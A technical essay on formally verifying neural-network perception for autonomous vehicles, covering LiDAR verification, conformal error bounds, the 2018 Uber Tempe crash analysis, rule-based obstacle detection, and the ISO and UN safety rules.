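Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, studied a robot that moves among straight-sided obstacles and steers by LiDAR. A beam that hits a wall measures

r = s / cos φ,

where s is the robot's distance from the line of the wall and φ is the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the wall. If the robot never turns, φ stays fixed, and r changes in proportion to s. At 60°, for example, moving 10 cm closer to the wall always shortens the reading by 20 cm.

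The formula changes only when the beam moves to a different wall. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the floor into regions in which each beam always hits the same wall. To find the borders, they draw a line from every corner of every obstacle backwards along each beam's direction. When the robot crosses such a line, that beam passes the corner. Inside a region, the robot's position determines the whole scan through exact linear formulas, so the readings can't vary independently as they do in the bounding boxes of Tiler's tiles.

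A solver then checks, for each pair of regions, whether the network could steer the robot from the first into the second in one time step. The method marks every region that contains an obstacle as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any region from which the robot can reach an unsafe one. When there are no more regions to mark, a robot that starts in any unmarked region will never collide.

With 12 corners and 298 beams, the program found all 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. But these regions form about 20 billion pairs, and checking them at one second each would take more than 600 years. Sun and colleagues group regions to rule out many pairs at once, but they report times only for the separate steps and give no finished map of safe starting positions.

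The fixed heading suits a drone that always faces the same way, but a car has to turn, which changes φ too. If a car in the middle of a corridor 1.5 metres wide turns by 1°, a beam that hit the wall at a right angle lengthens by about a tenth of a millimetre, but one that hit it at 80° from the perpendicular can lengthen from 4.32 to 4.79 metres.

### A proof for about 40 beams

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) included the turning. Their car drives at up to 2.4 metres per second through corridors with right-angled bends. A neural network receives the LiDAR distances and directly sets the steering angle, between 15° left and 15° right. They trained the network by trial and error in simulation, rewarding every step without a crash and penalising sharp steering on the straights.

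The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide and drives for seven seconds, which takes it around one bend. The verifier, Verisig, computes a set containing every position, speed and heading the car could have at each moment. The proof succeeds if the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall. To keep these sets tight, Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide and verified each separately, using pieces of 0.2 or 0.1 cm if that failed.

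Verisig verified ten of twelve networks that used 21 beams. With 41 beams, each of the 100 pieces of the starting strip took 3.3 hours on average, or almost two weeks of processor time in total. Two pieces were still unfinished after 24 hours, which strictly leaves 2% of the strip unproved. Verisig produced no proof with 61 beams, far fewer than the 1,081 on the car's LiDAR.

Ivanov and colleagues explain that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of beams. Near a bend, a beam may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility. Ten such beams give 1,024 combinations, but as at the edge of the road sign, most of these can't occur. Because the corner always lies between two neighbouring beams, only 11 remain. Their tests averaged 1.3 to 3.0 paths with 21 beams and 2.1 with 41. These measurements therefore don't show the worst-case exponential growth,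 although the possibilities also multiply from one time step to the next.

The network accounted for only 5% to 20% of the verification time. The car's motion and the LiDAR model took most of the rest, so a faster network verifier alone would help little. Verifying the car on each stretch of track separately may help more. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for a simulated car with 21 LiDAR beams, but assumes the controller always has correct information about which stretch the car is on.

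### What happened in a real corridor

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car through a corridor with the same dimensions. Each of the twelve networks made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the corridor unaltered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. Grouped by the outcome of the verification, the results were:

| Verification | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, corridor unaltered |
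|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, 91% of all runs were safe, which shows that the networks usually drive safely when the corridor resembles the model. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in such a corridor. Their figures don't support this, because the two networks without a proof did as well as the ten with one.

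In the unaltered corridor, only 60% of the runs were safe, and one verified network crashed in all ten. A shiny surface can deflect a beam, and the LiDAR then reports no obstacle in that direction. The proof assumed that every beam returns the distance to the nearest wall, so it didn't apply to these scans. Networks that Verisig could prove safe with the larger pieces did better here, possibly because their steering is less sensitive to changes in the scan. The evidence is thin, though, and the counts differ between versions of the paper. For one network, the preprint by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, lists nine safe runs out of ten, while the published version lists five.

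Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five random beams near the bend. Four of the networks then drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs in the unaltered corridor. Attempts to train a network that copes with missing beams failed. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) has since used the same simulated car, with three or five beams missing or with noise of up to a metre, to test a monitor that checks for danger during the drive.

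### Measuring the error instead of modelling the sensor

Reflections are hard to describe with a formula, but engineers can measure how much error they cause in the perception software. In December 2025, Geng and colleagues published a method that uses such measurements in a closed-loop proof. It relies on conformal prediction, which calculates a limit on the next error from past ones.

Suppose a car makes 19 test drives, and an engineer notes the largest perception error in each. If a 20th drive takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it exceeds the 18th-smallest of the first 19 is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%. If the 18th-smallest is 0.12, then 0.12 is a limit that holds with 90% confidence. In general, for N drives and an allowed failure rate α, the limit is the error with rank

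⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 5%, the 19 drives give rank 19, the largest error seen. For α = 1% they give rank 20, which doesn't exist, so a limit at that level takes at least 99 drives.

This works for any network and any distribution of errors. Errors within a drive may depend on one another, because only the largest error from each drive is used. The drives have to be comparable, with the same controller, corridor and range of starting positions. The stated confidence is an average over possible sets of test drives. With 1,000 drives and a target of 95%, the true confidence for a particular set typically differs from the target by 0.7 percentage points.

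If the errors are large only at the bend, a single limit for the whole track is looser than necessary everywhere else. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, February 2025) proposes a separate limit for each region of the state space. For each region, the method takes the largest error from each drive while the vehicle is in that region, then applies the same ranking. It gives every region an equal share of the allowed failure rate, while the December method lets the shares differ.

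For example, suppose 5% of drives may break a limit, with 1% assigned to the straight and 4% to the bend. With 1,000 drives, the limit for the straight is the 991st-smallest error there, and the limit for the bend is the 961st-smallest. The chance of breaking either limit is at most 1% + 4% = 5%. An equal split would put the bend's limit at rank 976, which could be much higher if a few drives had very large errors there. On the straight, where the errors are small and similar, using rank 991 instead of 976 raises the limit only slightly.

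### From error limits to a proof about the drive

The second half of the method is purely deductive. The verifier starts with the set of all possible initial states. For each state, it allows every perceived value within the region's error limit, works out the steering commands these values can lead to, and computes a set that contains every state the car can reach in the next time step. It repeats this to the end of the drive. If a set spans two regions, the verifier splits it and applies each region's error limit to the part inside it.

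Any drive whose errors stay within the limits must remain inside these sets. At least 95% of drives have such errors, so if no set touches a wall, at most 5% of drives can end in a crash. This 5% covers the whole drive, so it doesn't accumulate from step to step. The proof requires a model of how the car moves and steers, but not of the LiDAR.

Geng and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of the racing car with 21 beams. Here the network estimates the car's distance from a reference path and its heading error, rather than steering. They trained it on almost three million scans from positions throughout the corridor. A small change in position can change a scan drastically, so they added a particle filter. The filter keeps 2,000 guesses about the car's state, moves each one as the car would move, and favours those that fit the network's output.

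They simulated 4,000 five-second drives around one bend. Most of the error occurred near the corner. They used 1,000 drives to choose the regions, 1,000 to set the limits and 2,000 to test them. For comparison, they ran the same proof with limits that depend on the time since the start, using an earlier method by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues.

| Error limits | Total area of the sets (m²) | Proved distance from the walls (cm) | Test drives within the limits | Hours |
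|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 regions | 2.456 | 20.95 | 97.5% | 212.5 |
| 8 regions | 2.469 | 21.12 | 97.4% | 211.0 |
| 4 regions | 2.596 | 16.55 | 97.1% | 225.7 |
| By time, smallest area | 2.469 | 19.82 | 94.6% | 195.5 |
| By time, greatest distance | 2.479 | 19.99 | 94.7% | 198.0 |

The area shrinks by only 0.5%, and the proved distance grows by only about a centimetre. With only four regions, the car's proved distance is shorter than with limits that depend on time. The much tighter predictions came from a simpler task. In it, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, and a network reads the car's position from blurred images. There the regions made the sets 21% smaller, but the proof took five times as long.

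The regions probably could not help much in the racing test. All the drives start within about a metre of each other and use the same throttle, so they reach the corner within roughly half a second of each other. The time since the start is therefore almost as informative to the verifier as the position. On a drive with traffic, stops or several laps, it would be much less informative, and limits by region should have a clearer advantage.

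The result also falls short of the 30 cm that Ivanov and colleagues required. The motion model tracks a single point on the car, so half the car's width has to fit into the 21 cm as well.

Whenever the verifier can't determine whether the car steers left or right, it has to follow both cases, so the number of cases can double at each step. Geng and colleagues merge similar cases once there are more than 300. Lowering this limit to 100 cut the computing time to 109 hours and left the distance from the walls unchanged. Lowering it to 25 cut the time to 49 hours but reduced the distance to 9 cm.

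A failure rate of 5% per bend is far too high for a road vehicle. To reach one in a million, with that risk split into nine equal shares, the engineer would need nine million calibration drives, or about 520 days of continuous driving. The published limits come from simulation, so they don't account for the reflections that caused the real crashes. Repeating the 2,000 drives used to set the regions and limits would take less than three hours of driving in a real corridor, but it would also require time to reset the car and a system that records its true position. Near a shiny wall, however, the measured errors might be too large for any proof to succeed.

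### Where an error changes the steering, and where that matters

The racing car's controller adds the estimated heading error and the estimated distance from the path, and steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the sum. A perception error therefore changes the steering only if it changes that sign. If the estimated sum is off by 0.2, the car still steers correctly when the true sum is 0.5, but when the true sum is 0.1, the estimate can be −0.1 and the car steers the wrong way.

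A wrong command may still be harmless. Commands come a tenth of a second apart, and in that time full steering at top speed turns the car by about 8° and moves it less than 2 cm sideways. If the car is in the middle of the corridor, the next command can correct this. Five wrong commands in a row turn the car by 41° and move it 41 cm sideways. A car that started in the middle is then 34 cm from the wall, but one that started 40 cm from the wall has hit it.

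An error map of perception alone would give all these positions the same colour. The closed-loop proof distinguishes them, but the method for choosing the regions takes little account of the difference, and its formula does not include the distance to the wall. The method favours small limits in places the car visits often and early in the drive, using a weight that falls by 7.5% at each step. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, a little more than halfway through the drive, when the weight has fallen to about an eighth of its initial value.

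It might be better to use most of the 5% just before and after the corner, where a tighter limit could increase the proved distance. Limits could be looser where there is plenty of room, as long as the resulting uncertainty doesn't persist into the corner.

### Checking whether the map still fits

Every guarantee of this kind assumes that the car drives in conditions like those of the test drives. Yang and Rinard's check for inputs outside the specification examines one scan at a time, but an error rate can rise even if each scan looks normal. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, August 2025) proposes comparing the error rates themselves.

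They first build a map offline. For each tile of the state space, they collect position estimates and compute a range for the probability of each size of error. A program then finds the lowest probability of a safe drive that these ranges allow. Before deploying the system somewhere new, they collect data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges.

Take a simplified tile in which an estimate is either right or wrong, and suppose 190 of 200 estimates are right offline. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is 91.0% to 97.6%. In the new place, the engineer collects another 200 estimates. If every share was equally likely beforehand, the calculation gives:

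| Right in the new place | Probability that the old range still holds |
|---|---|
| 190 of 200 | 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 27% |
| 160 of 200 | Practically 0% |

The result is a two-part guarantee, such as 70% confidence that the map still fits and, if it does, at least a 58% chance of a safe drive. Wider ranges make the map more likely to fit but reduce the guaranteed chance of a safe drive.

Peper and colleagues tested the idea on the hill-climbing car and on a simulated agent that has to reach a target, but not on the racing car. For the agent, confidence in the map was between 65% and 78% when nothing had changed, and zero in all ten tests with a shifted sensor. That separation is less impressive than it looks because the agent failed in half of its runs even with the smallest shift, about a fifth of the width of the space. Counting failures would therefore have revealed the problem. They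 left out smaller shifts because they couldn't classify them clearly.

The single confidence figure is also too high. The guarantee requires the map to fit in every tile at once, but Peper and colleagues report the median confidence over the tiles, which doesn't show how low it falls in the worse half. Even the lowest value, which they describe as conservative, is too high. If each of 100 tiles independently has a 99% chance of fitting, the chance that all fit is 37%.

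Other methods run during the drive. *ModelGuard* (2021) checks whether recorded inputs and outputs are still consistent with a model, and its tests included a model car. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) aims to correct a perceived value, such as the distance from the lane centre, before the controller acts on it.

The median would be a particularly poor choice for the racing car, because the car's errors occur mostly near the corner, which is a small part of the track. A new glass door there could make the estimates useless in every corner tile without changing the median. An engineer would do better to test the tiles around the corner separately and require all of them to fit. With fewer tiles, the same number of drives would also provide more data for each.

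## The 2018 Tempe crash and what deployment asks of an error map

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's records to reconstruct how the software labelled her during those seconds and what it did with each label. An error map could have shown that the labels were wrong, but not how the software would use them.

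### How each new label changed the predicted path

The vehicle was a Volvo with Uber's sensors and software, travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane. The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. If an object in a traffic lane was labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle", its goal was usually to follow that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

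| Seconds before impact | Distance (m) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 | Other (from LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 51 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 49 | Bicycle | Stationary |
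| 2.5 | 47 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 | Bicycle | Along the Volvo's lane |

The distance of 74 metres comes from NTSB, and the others are estimates from the recorded speeds.

The width of the road implies that the woman walked about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. One second of LiDAR positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the Volvo's lane, however the software classified her. But the software never predicted that she would cross, because it kept discarding her earlier positions or assuming that she would follow the lane.

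The automated driving system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. Stopping from 45 mph within both limits takes about 42 metres, so the vehicle could have begun a non-emergency stop as late as just over two seconds before impact.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The software was also designed not to brake hard unless doing so could prevent a collision, so after the delay it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds while streaming a television show on a phone. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

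### What a map could have shown

An engineer could have placed a model of a person pushing a bicycle on a simulated road, side-on to the sensor, and mapped the classifier's label at every distance from 20 to 110 metres. If the simulation was accurate, the map would have shown wrong labels over much of that range.

The engineer would have had to think to include that shape, which differs from both a pedestrian and a cyclist. The map might also have needed a variable for the distance to the nearest crosswalk. The NTSB says the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not account for. This seems to conflict with another passage, which says the software could predict a path for pedestrians away from crosswalks if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Whichever passage is right, a map of distance, angle and shape alone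 could have missed the effect of location.

The share of green tiles is a poor measure for software that discards earlier positions. Suppose 95% of a map is green, but a thin red strip crosses it every 5 metres. A car at 20 metres per second reaches a new strip every quarter of a second, so its software never builds up more tracking history than that. An engineer should also count how often the label changes along each line of approach.

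The remaining causes lay outside the classifier. Uber's software discarded the tracking history, assumed that unknown objects stay still, and delayed braking. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

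After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version, which labelled the woman correctly from about 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That version also contained other changes, so the test doesn't show how much each one helped. The test also covers only a single scene that Uber's engineers already knew.

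### Detecting obstacles without naming them

If the label caused so much trouble, a car might be safer if its emergency braking ignored labels altogether. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, argue that avoiding a collision requires knowing that an obstacle exists and how far away it is, but not what it is. Let O₁, O₂, … be the areas that the obstacles occupy. A car at position x avoids all of them if

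x is not in O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ …,

where ∪ joins the areas into one. The condition depends only on the combined area, so a program that confuses a bicycle with a car can still check it.

This means that, for each obstacle, a detector only has to find a line on the road that the self-driving car must not cross. It may underestimate the distance to an obstacle, which makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, but it must not overestimate the distance by more than a known amount. It doesn't need to detect a car hidden behind a wall if it detects the wall.

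Bansal and colleagues also reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the software failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion in the vehicle's path. The fourth, Tempe, fits this pattern less well because Uber's software detected the woman and tracked her until the impact.

### A height limit from the angles of the beams

When the requirement is only to detect whether an obstacle exists and how far away it is, a program without a neural network can meet it, and the program's limits can be derived from geometry. Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, an existing program that first separates the ground from obstacles. A LiDAR on the roof sends out a vertical fan of beams in each direction. On flat ground, the line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is level. If the next beam hits an upright obstacle, the line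 from the previous point slopes upwards. The program marks a point as an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10°.

A beam that points down at an angle ξ from a sensor at height H has, at distance D, a height of

H − D · tan ξ.

The sensor on the cars of Waymo, a self-driving car company, is 2.18 metres above the ground. Assume for illustration that its beams are 0.3° apart and that an obstacle stands 40 metres ahead:

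| Angle below horizontal | Where the beam goes |
|---|---|
| 3.2° | Hits the ground at 39.1 m |
| 2.9° | Reaches the obstacle 16 cm above the ground |
| 2.6° | Reaches the obstacle 37 cm above the ground |

If the obstacle is at least 37 cm tall, two beams hit it and the line between the two points is vertical. The slope goes from level to vertical in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more, and the program always detects the obstacle. If the obstacle is 30 cm tall, one beam hits it. The slope from the last ground point is 9.6°, just below the threshold, and the program misses it. If the same obstacle is half a metre closer, the slope is 23° and the program detects it.

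The smallest detectable height therefore zigzags with distance, but a simple bound covers the worst case. At distance x, neighbouring beams are about 0.0052x apart in height. The lowest beam that clears the ground is at most one gap up, and the next is at most two gaps up. An obstacle of height y therefore always catches two beams if

y ≥ 0.0105x.

This has the form of the bound that Bansal and colleagues propose, y ≥ ax + b, with a = 0.0105 and b = 0. They calculate the zigzag limit from the sensor's real beam angles and fit a straight line above it. For Waymo's sensor, the zigzag limit stays below half a metre out to 75 metres in all the cases they plot, including surfaces that lean at 60° and obstacles that start 27 cm above the ground, like the body of a car.

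The bound holds under three conditions:

1. Every beam that hits something solid within range produces a return. Fog, dust, and very shiny, dark or transparent surfaces can violate this.
2. The obstacle is wide enough for the beams to hit it, which at 75 metres means about 18 cm.
3. At least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle. For Waymo's roof sensor, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, so other sensors have to cover that area.

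The first condition is similar to the assumption that failed in the racing car's corridor, where shiny surfaces deflected the beams. A rule-based detector still has this problem, but an engineer can state the condition in one sentence and check where it fails.

### The test on real scans

Bansal and colleagues ran the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each one again in every frame, 7,565 were beyond the minimum distance and posed a risk of collision. An automatic check counted 7,402 of these as detected and 163 as possible misses, which the team then inspected by hand. They attributed 153 to label boxes that were larger than the object or out of place, and the other ten to the program splitting one vehicle into two obstacles. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the 7,565 obstacles.

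The result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The automatic check alone gives a miss rate of 2.2%, and the team that proposed the method judged the doubtful cases. Frames from one scene are also far from independent. If each scene counts as one test, 16 scenes without a miss show only, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses something in at most 17% of such scenes.

The labelled objects were vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and unknown objects, most of them probably much taller than half a metre, so the test gives little evidence about objects close to the height limit. It also didn't count false alarms, so it wouldn't have penalised a detector that reported an obstacle everywhere, even though no car could drive with one.

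### From a detection distance to a speed

A detection distance is useful to an engineer because it sets a safe speed. A car at speed v travels vt during the reaction time t and another v²/(2a) while braking at a. To stop within the detection distance d, it needs

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

so the highest safe speed is

v = √((at)² + 2ad) − at.

Take an obstacle 21 cm tall. By the bound above, the detector is certain to find it from 20 metres away. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the formula gives 12.8 metres per second, or 46 km/h. The car covers 6.4 metres before it brakes and 13.6 metres while braking. Other assumptions give:

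| Detection distance | Reaction time | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 46 km/h |
| 20 m | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 38 km/h |
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 39 km/h |
| 40 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 69 km/h |

These values are illustrative, leave no safety margin, and assume that the obstacle stands still. At the Tempe vehicle's 72 km/h, stopping with the same reaction time and braking takes 43 metres. Its LiDAR detected the woman from about 100 metres, so the sensor had more than enough range.

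### A second detector that checks the first

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines the rule-based detector with ordinary self-driving software, which uses neural networks and drives the car. The detector runs alongside it and looks for obstacles that the networks have missed. If it finds one that the car could hit before stopping, it applies the brakes. The car also has to stay below a speed calculated as above.

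The published formula for that speed wrongly puts the last term, −at, inside the square root, which could be dangerous. In the 20-metre example, the misprinted formula gives 56 km/h instead of 46, and a car driving at that speed would hit the obstacle at 36 km/h. The proof contains the correct equation, and the speed limit in the experiments matches it.

In those experiments, a simulated car approached a stationary car, which the researchers deleted from the neural networks' output. They used speeds of 5 to 40 metres per second and starting distances of 10 to 100 metres. The system did as well as a car that braked fully from the start at speeds below the calculated limit of 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h), but had more collisions than that car above it.

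The limit is about 1 km/h too high because it assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds, while the measured worst case for the safety check was about 0.05 seconds. More importantly, the proof covers the separation of ground from obstacles but not the system's steps for grouping points and filtering out noise. If the filter removes a real obstacle, the guarantee fails.

Perception Simplex would probably not have braked for the woman in Tempe. It ignores any obstacle that the main software has also detected, and Uber's software had detected an object where she was. Bansal and colleagues accept this limit in the similar case of a deer jumping in front of the car. Once the main software detects the deer, the safety check stops braking, even if the car then hits the deer, because hitting it may be better than hitting another vehicle. The system therefore protects against missed obstacles but not against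 a wrong prediction of where a detected obstacle will go.

### What the label still adds

The argument that labels are unnecessary assumes that the areas O₁, O₂, … are known. These areas change with time, and whether a path is safe depends on where the obstacles will be when the car arrives. Perception Simplex therefore calculates every place an obstacle could reach, given its current position, its speed and a maximum acceleration. If the speed is unknown, Bansal and colleagues recommend assuming a high one.

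This is safe but can be very restrictive. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a car at 72 km/h takes 3.8 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 2 metres per second can cover almost 8 metres and a cyclist at 6 metres per second can cover 23, while a lamp post can't move. A car that can't distinguish between them has to slow down for every post near the road or risk that some of them are people about to step out.

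Measured movement can partly replace a label. In Tempe, the woman's earlier positions would have been enough to predict her path without one. But a child standing at the kerb has no movement to measure, so the label provides the only warning. A car also needs labels for signs and traffic lights, because if it detects a stop sign only as an object, it will avoid the pole and drive through the junction.

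A reasonable design would therefore let a label add caution but not remove it. If the software labels an object a person, the car can slow down early. If the label is "other", or keeps changing, the car should still use the object's measured movement and allow for several possible paths. Under this rule, a red tile on an error map would matter most where the wrong label makes the car less cautious, such as where the classifier labels a pedestrian as a post.

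### What the standards and the UN rules require

A manufacturer that wants to use an error map as evidence has to fit it into a larger safety argument. The main standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards from systems that are working but have reached their limits, is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It requires manufacturers to look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as a person crossing with a bicycle at night, to test the system in known scenarios and ones they had not anticipated, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no error rate for perception, so each manufacturer has to justify its own.

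ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Manufacturers that follow it set safety requirements for each component, show that the training and test data suit the intended use, gather evidence that the component meets the requirements, and monitor it after release. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before a full standard exists, and its first three-year term runs until the end of 2027.

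On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

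The second was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) estimates roughly one month, which doesn't fit this timetable.

The rules centre on a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. According to UN News, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and virtual test tools must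 meet strict credibility criteria.

None of these summaries mentions formal proof, so a proved error map would be supporting evidence and would not replace tests. The credibility criteria matter for such a map because a proof, like a simulated test, depends on a sensor model. A manufacturer would have to compare the model with real scans and show, for example, how often a beam fails to return. For Tiler's sign map, the manufacturer would also have to fix the missed corner in the bounding boxes.

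### Putting a map to use

An error map is most directly useful for setting the operational design domain, the conditions under which the vehicle may drive itself. Uber restricted its vehicles in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but allowed them to drive in any light. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's limitations, including its failure to classify pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and predict their paths. If a map had shown that the detector was reliable for such pedestrians only within 30 metres, the formula above would have limited the speed to 58 km/h (36 mph), even for a pedestrian already standing in the lane.

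A green band further away can justify a higher speed only if the software keeps its earlier detections. At 72 km/h and ten scans a second, the car moves 2 metres between scans, so a green band at least 2 metres deep guarantees one correct scan as the car approaches. That scan doesn't help if a wrong label in the next one erases the detection, as happened in Tempe.

A map can also help engineers choose and place sensors. By the simple bound, halving the angle between the beams doubles the distance at which the detector is certain to find a 21 cm obstacle, from 20 to 40 metres, and raises the safe speed from 46 to 69 km/h. Mounting the sensor higher changes neither figure under this bound if the beams are evenly spaced, but it enlarges the blind area around the car. A neural network needs a separate map for each sensor layout.

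Red tiles can also guide the choice of new training data, once simulated scans have confirmed that the errors are real. Without that check, retraining may waste effort on scans that no position can produce. Retraining invalidates the old map, since the proof applied to the old weights. Redrawing the map after every update would be easy for the binarized sign network, which took seconds to map, but a serious burden for the camera classifiers, which took up to 19 hours per object.

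On the road, a car can use an error map to decide when to rely on a fallback. If a scan lies outside every bounding box, or could have come from an unverified tile, the car can slow down or give more weight to another sensor. The fallback has to trigger rarely enough that it can stay switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing its one-second delay, but it was then testing only at up to 25 mph.

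### What has to come from elsewhere

An error map doesn't show how often a vehicle will meet each situation. In Tempe, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of the road, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. A safety case needs counts like this to turn a failure in one tile into an expected number of collisions. Driving can supply some of these counts, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will correct a weakness in time. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash.

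Other evidence also has to cover objects and sensor faults missing from the model, and how the rest of the software responds to an error. A closed-loop model of the Tempe crash would have to include the one-second delay, the limits on braking and the labels' effect on the predicted path.

Some causes of the Tempe crash were organisational. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles and rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching the road. A manufacturer that relies on a human to take over in its red tiles therefore needs evidence about that person's attention as well as about the classifier.
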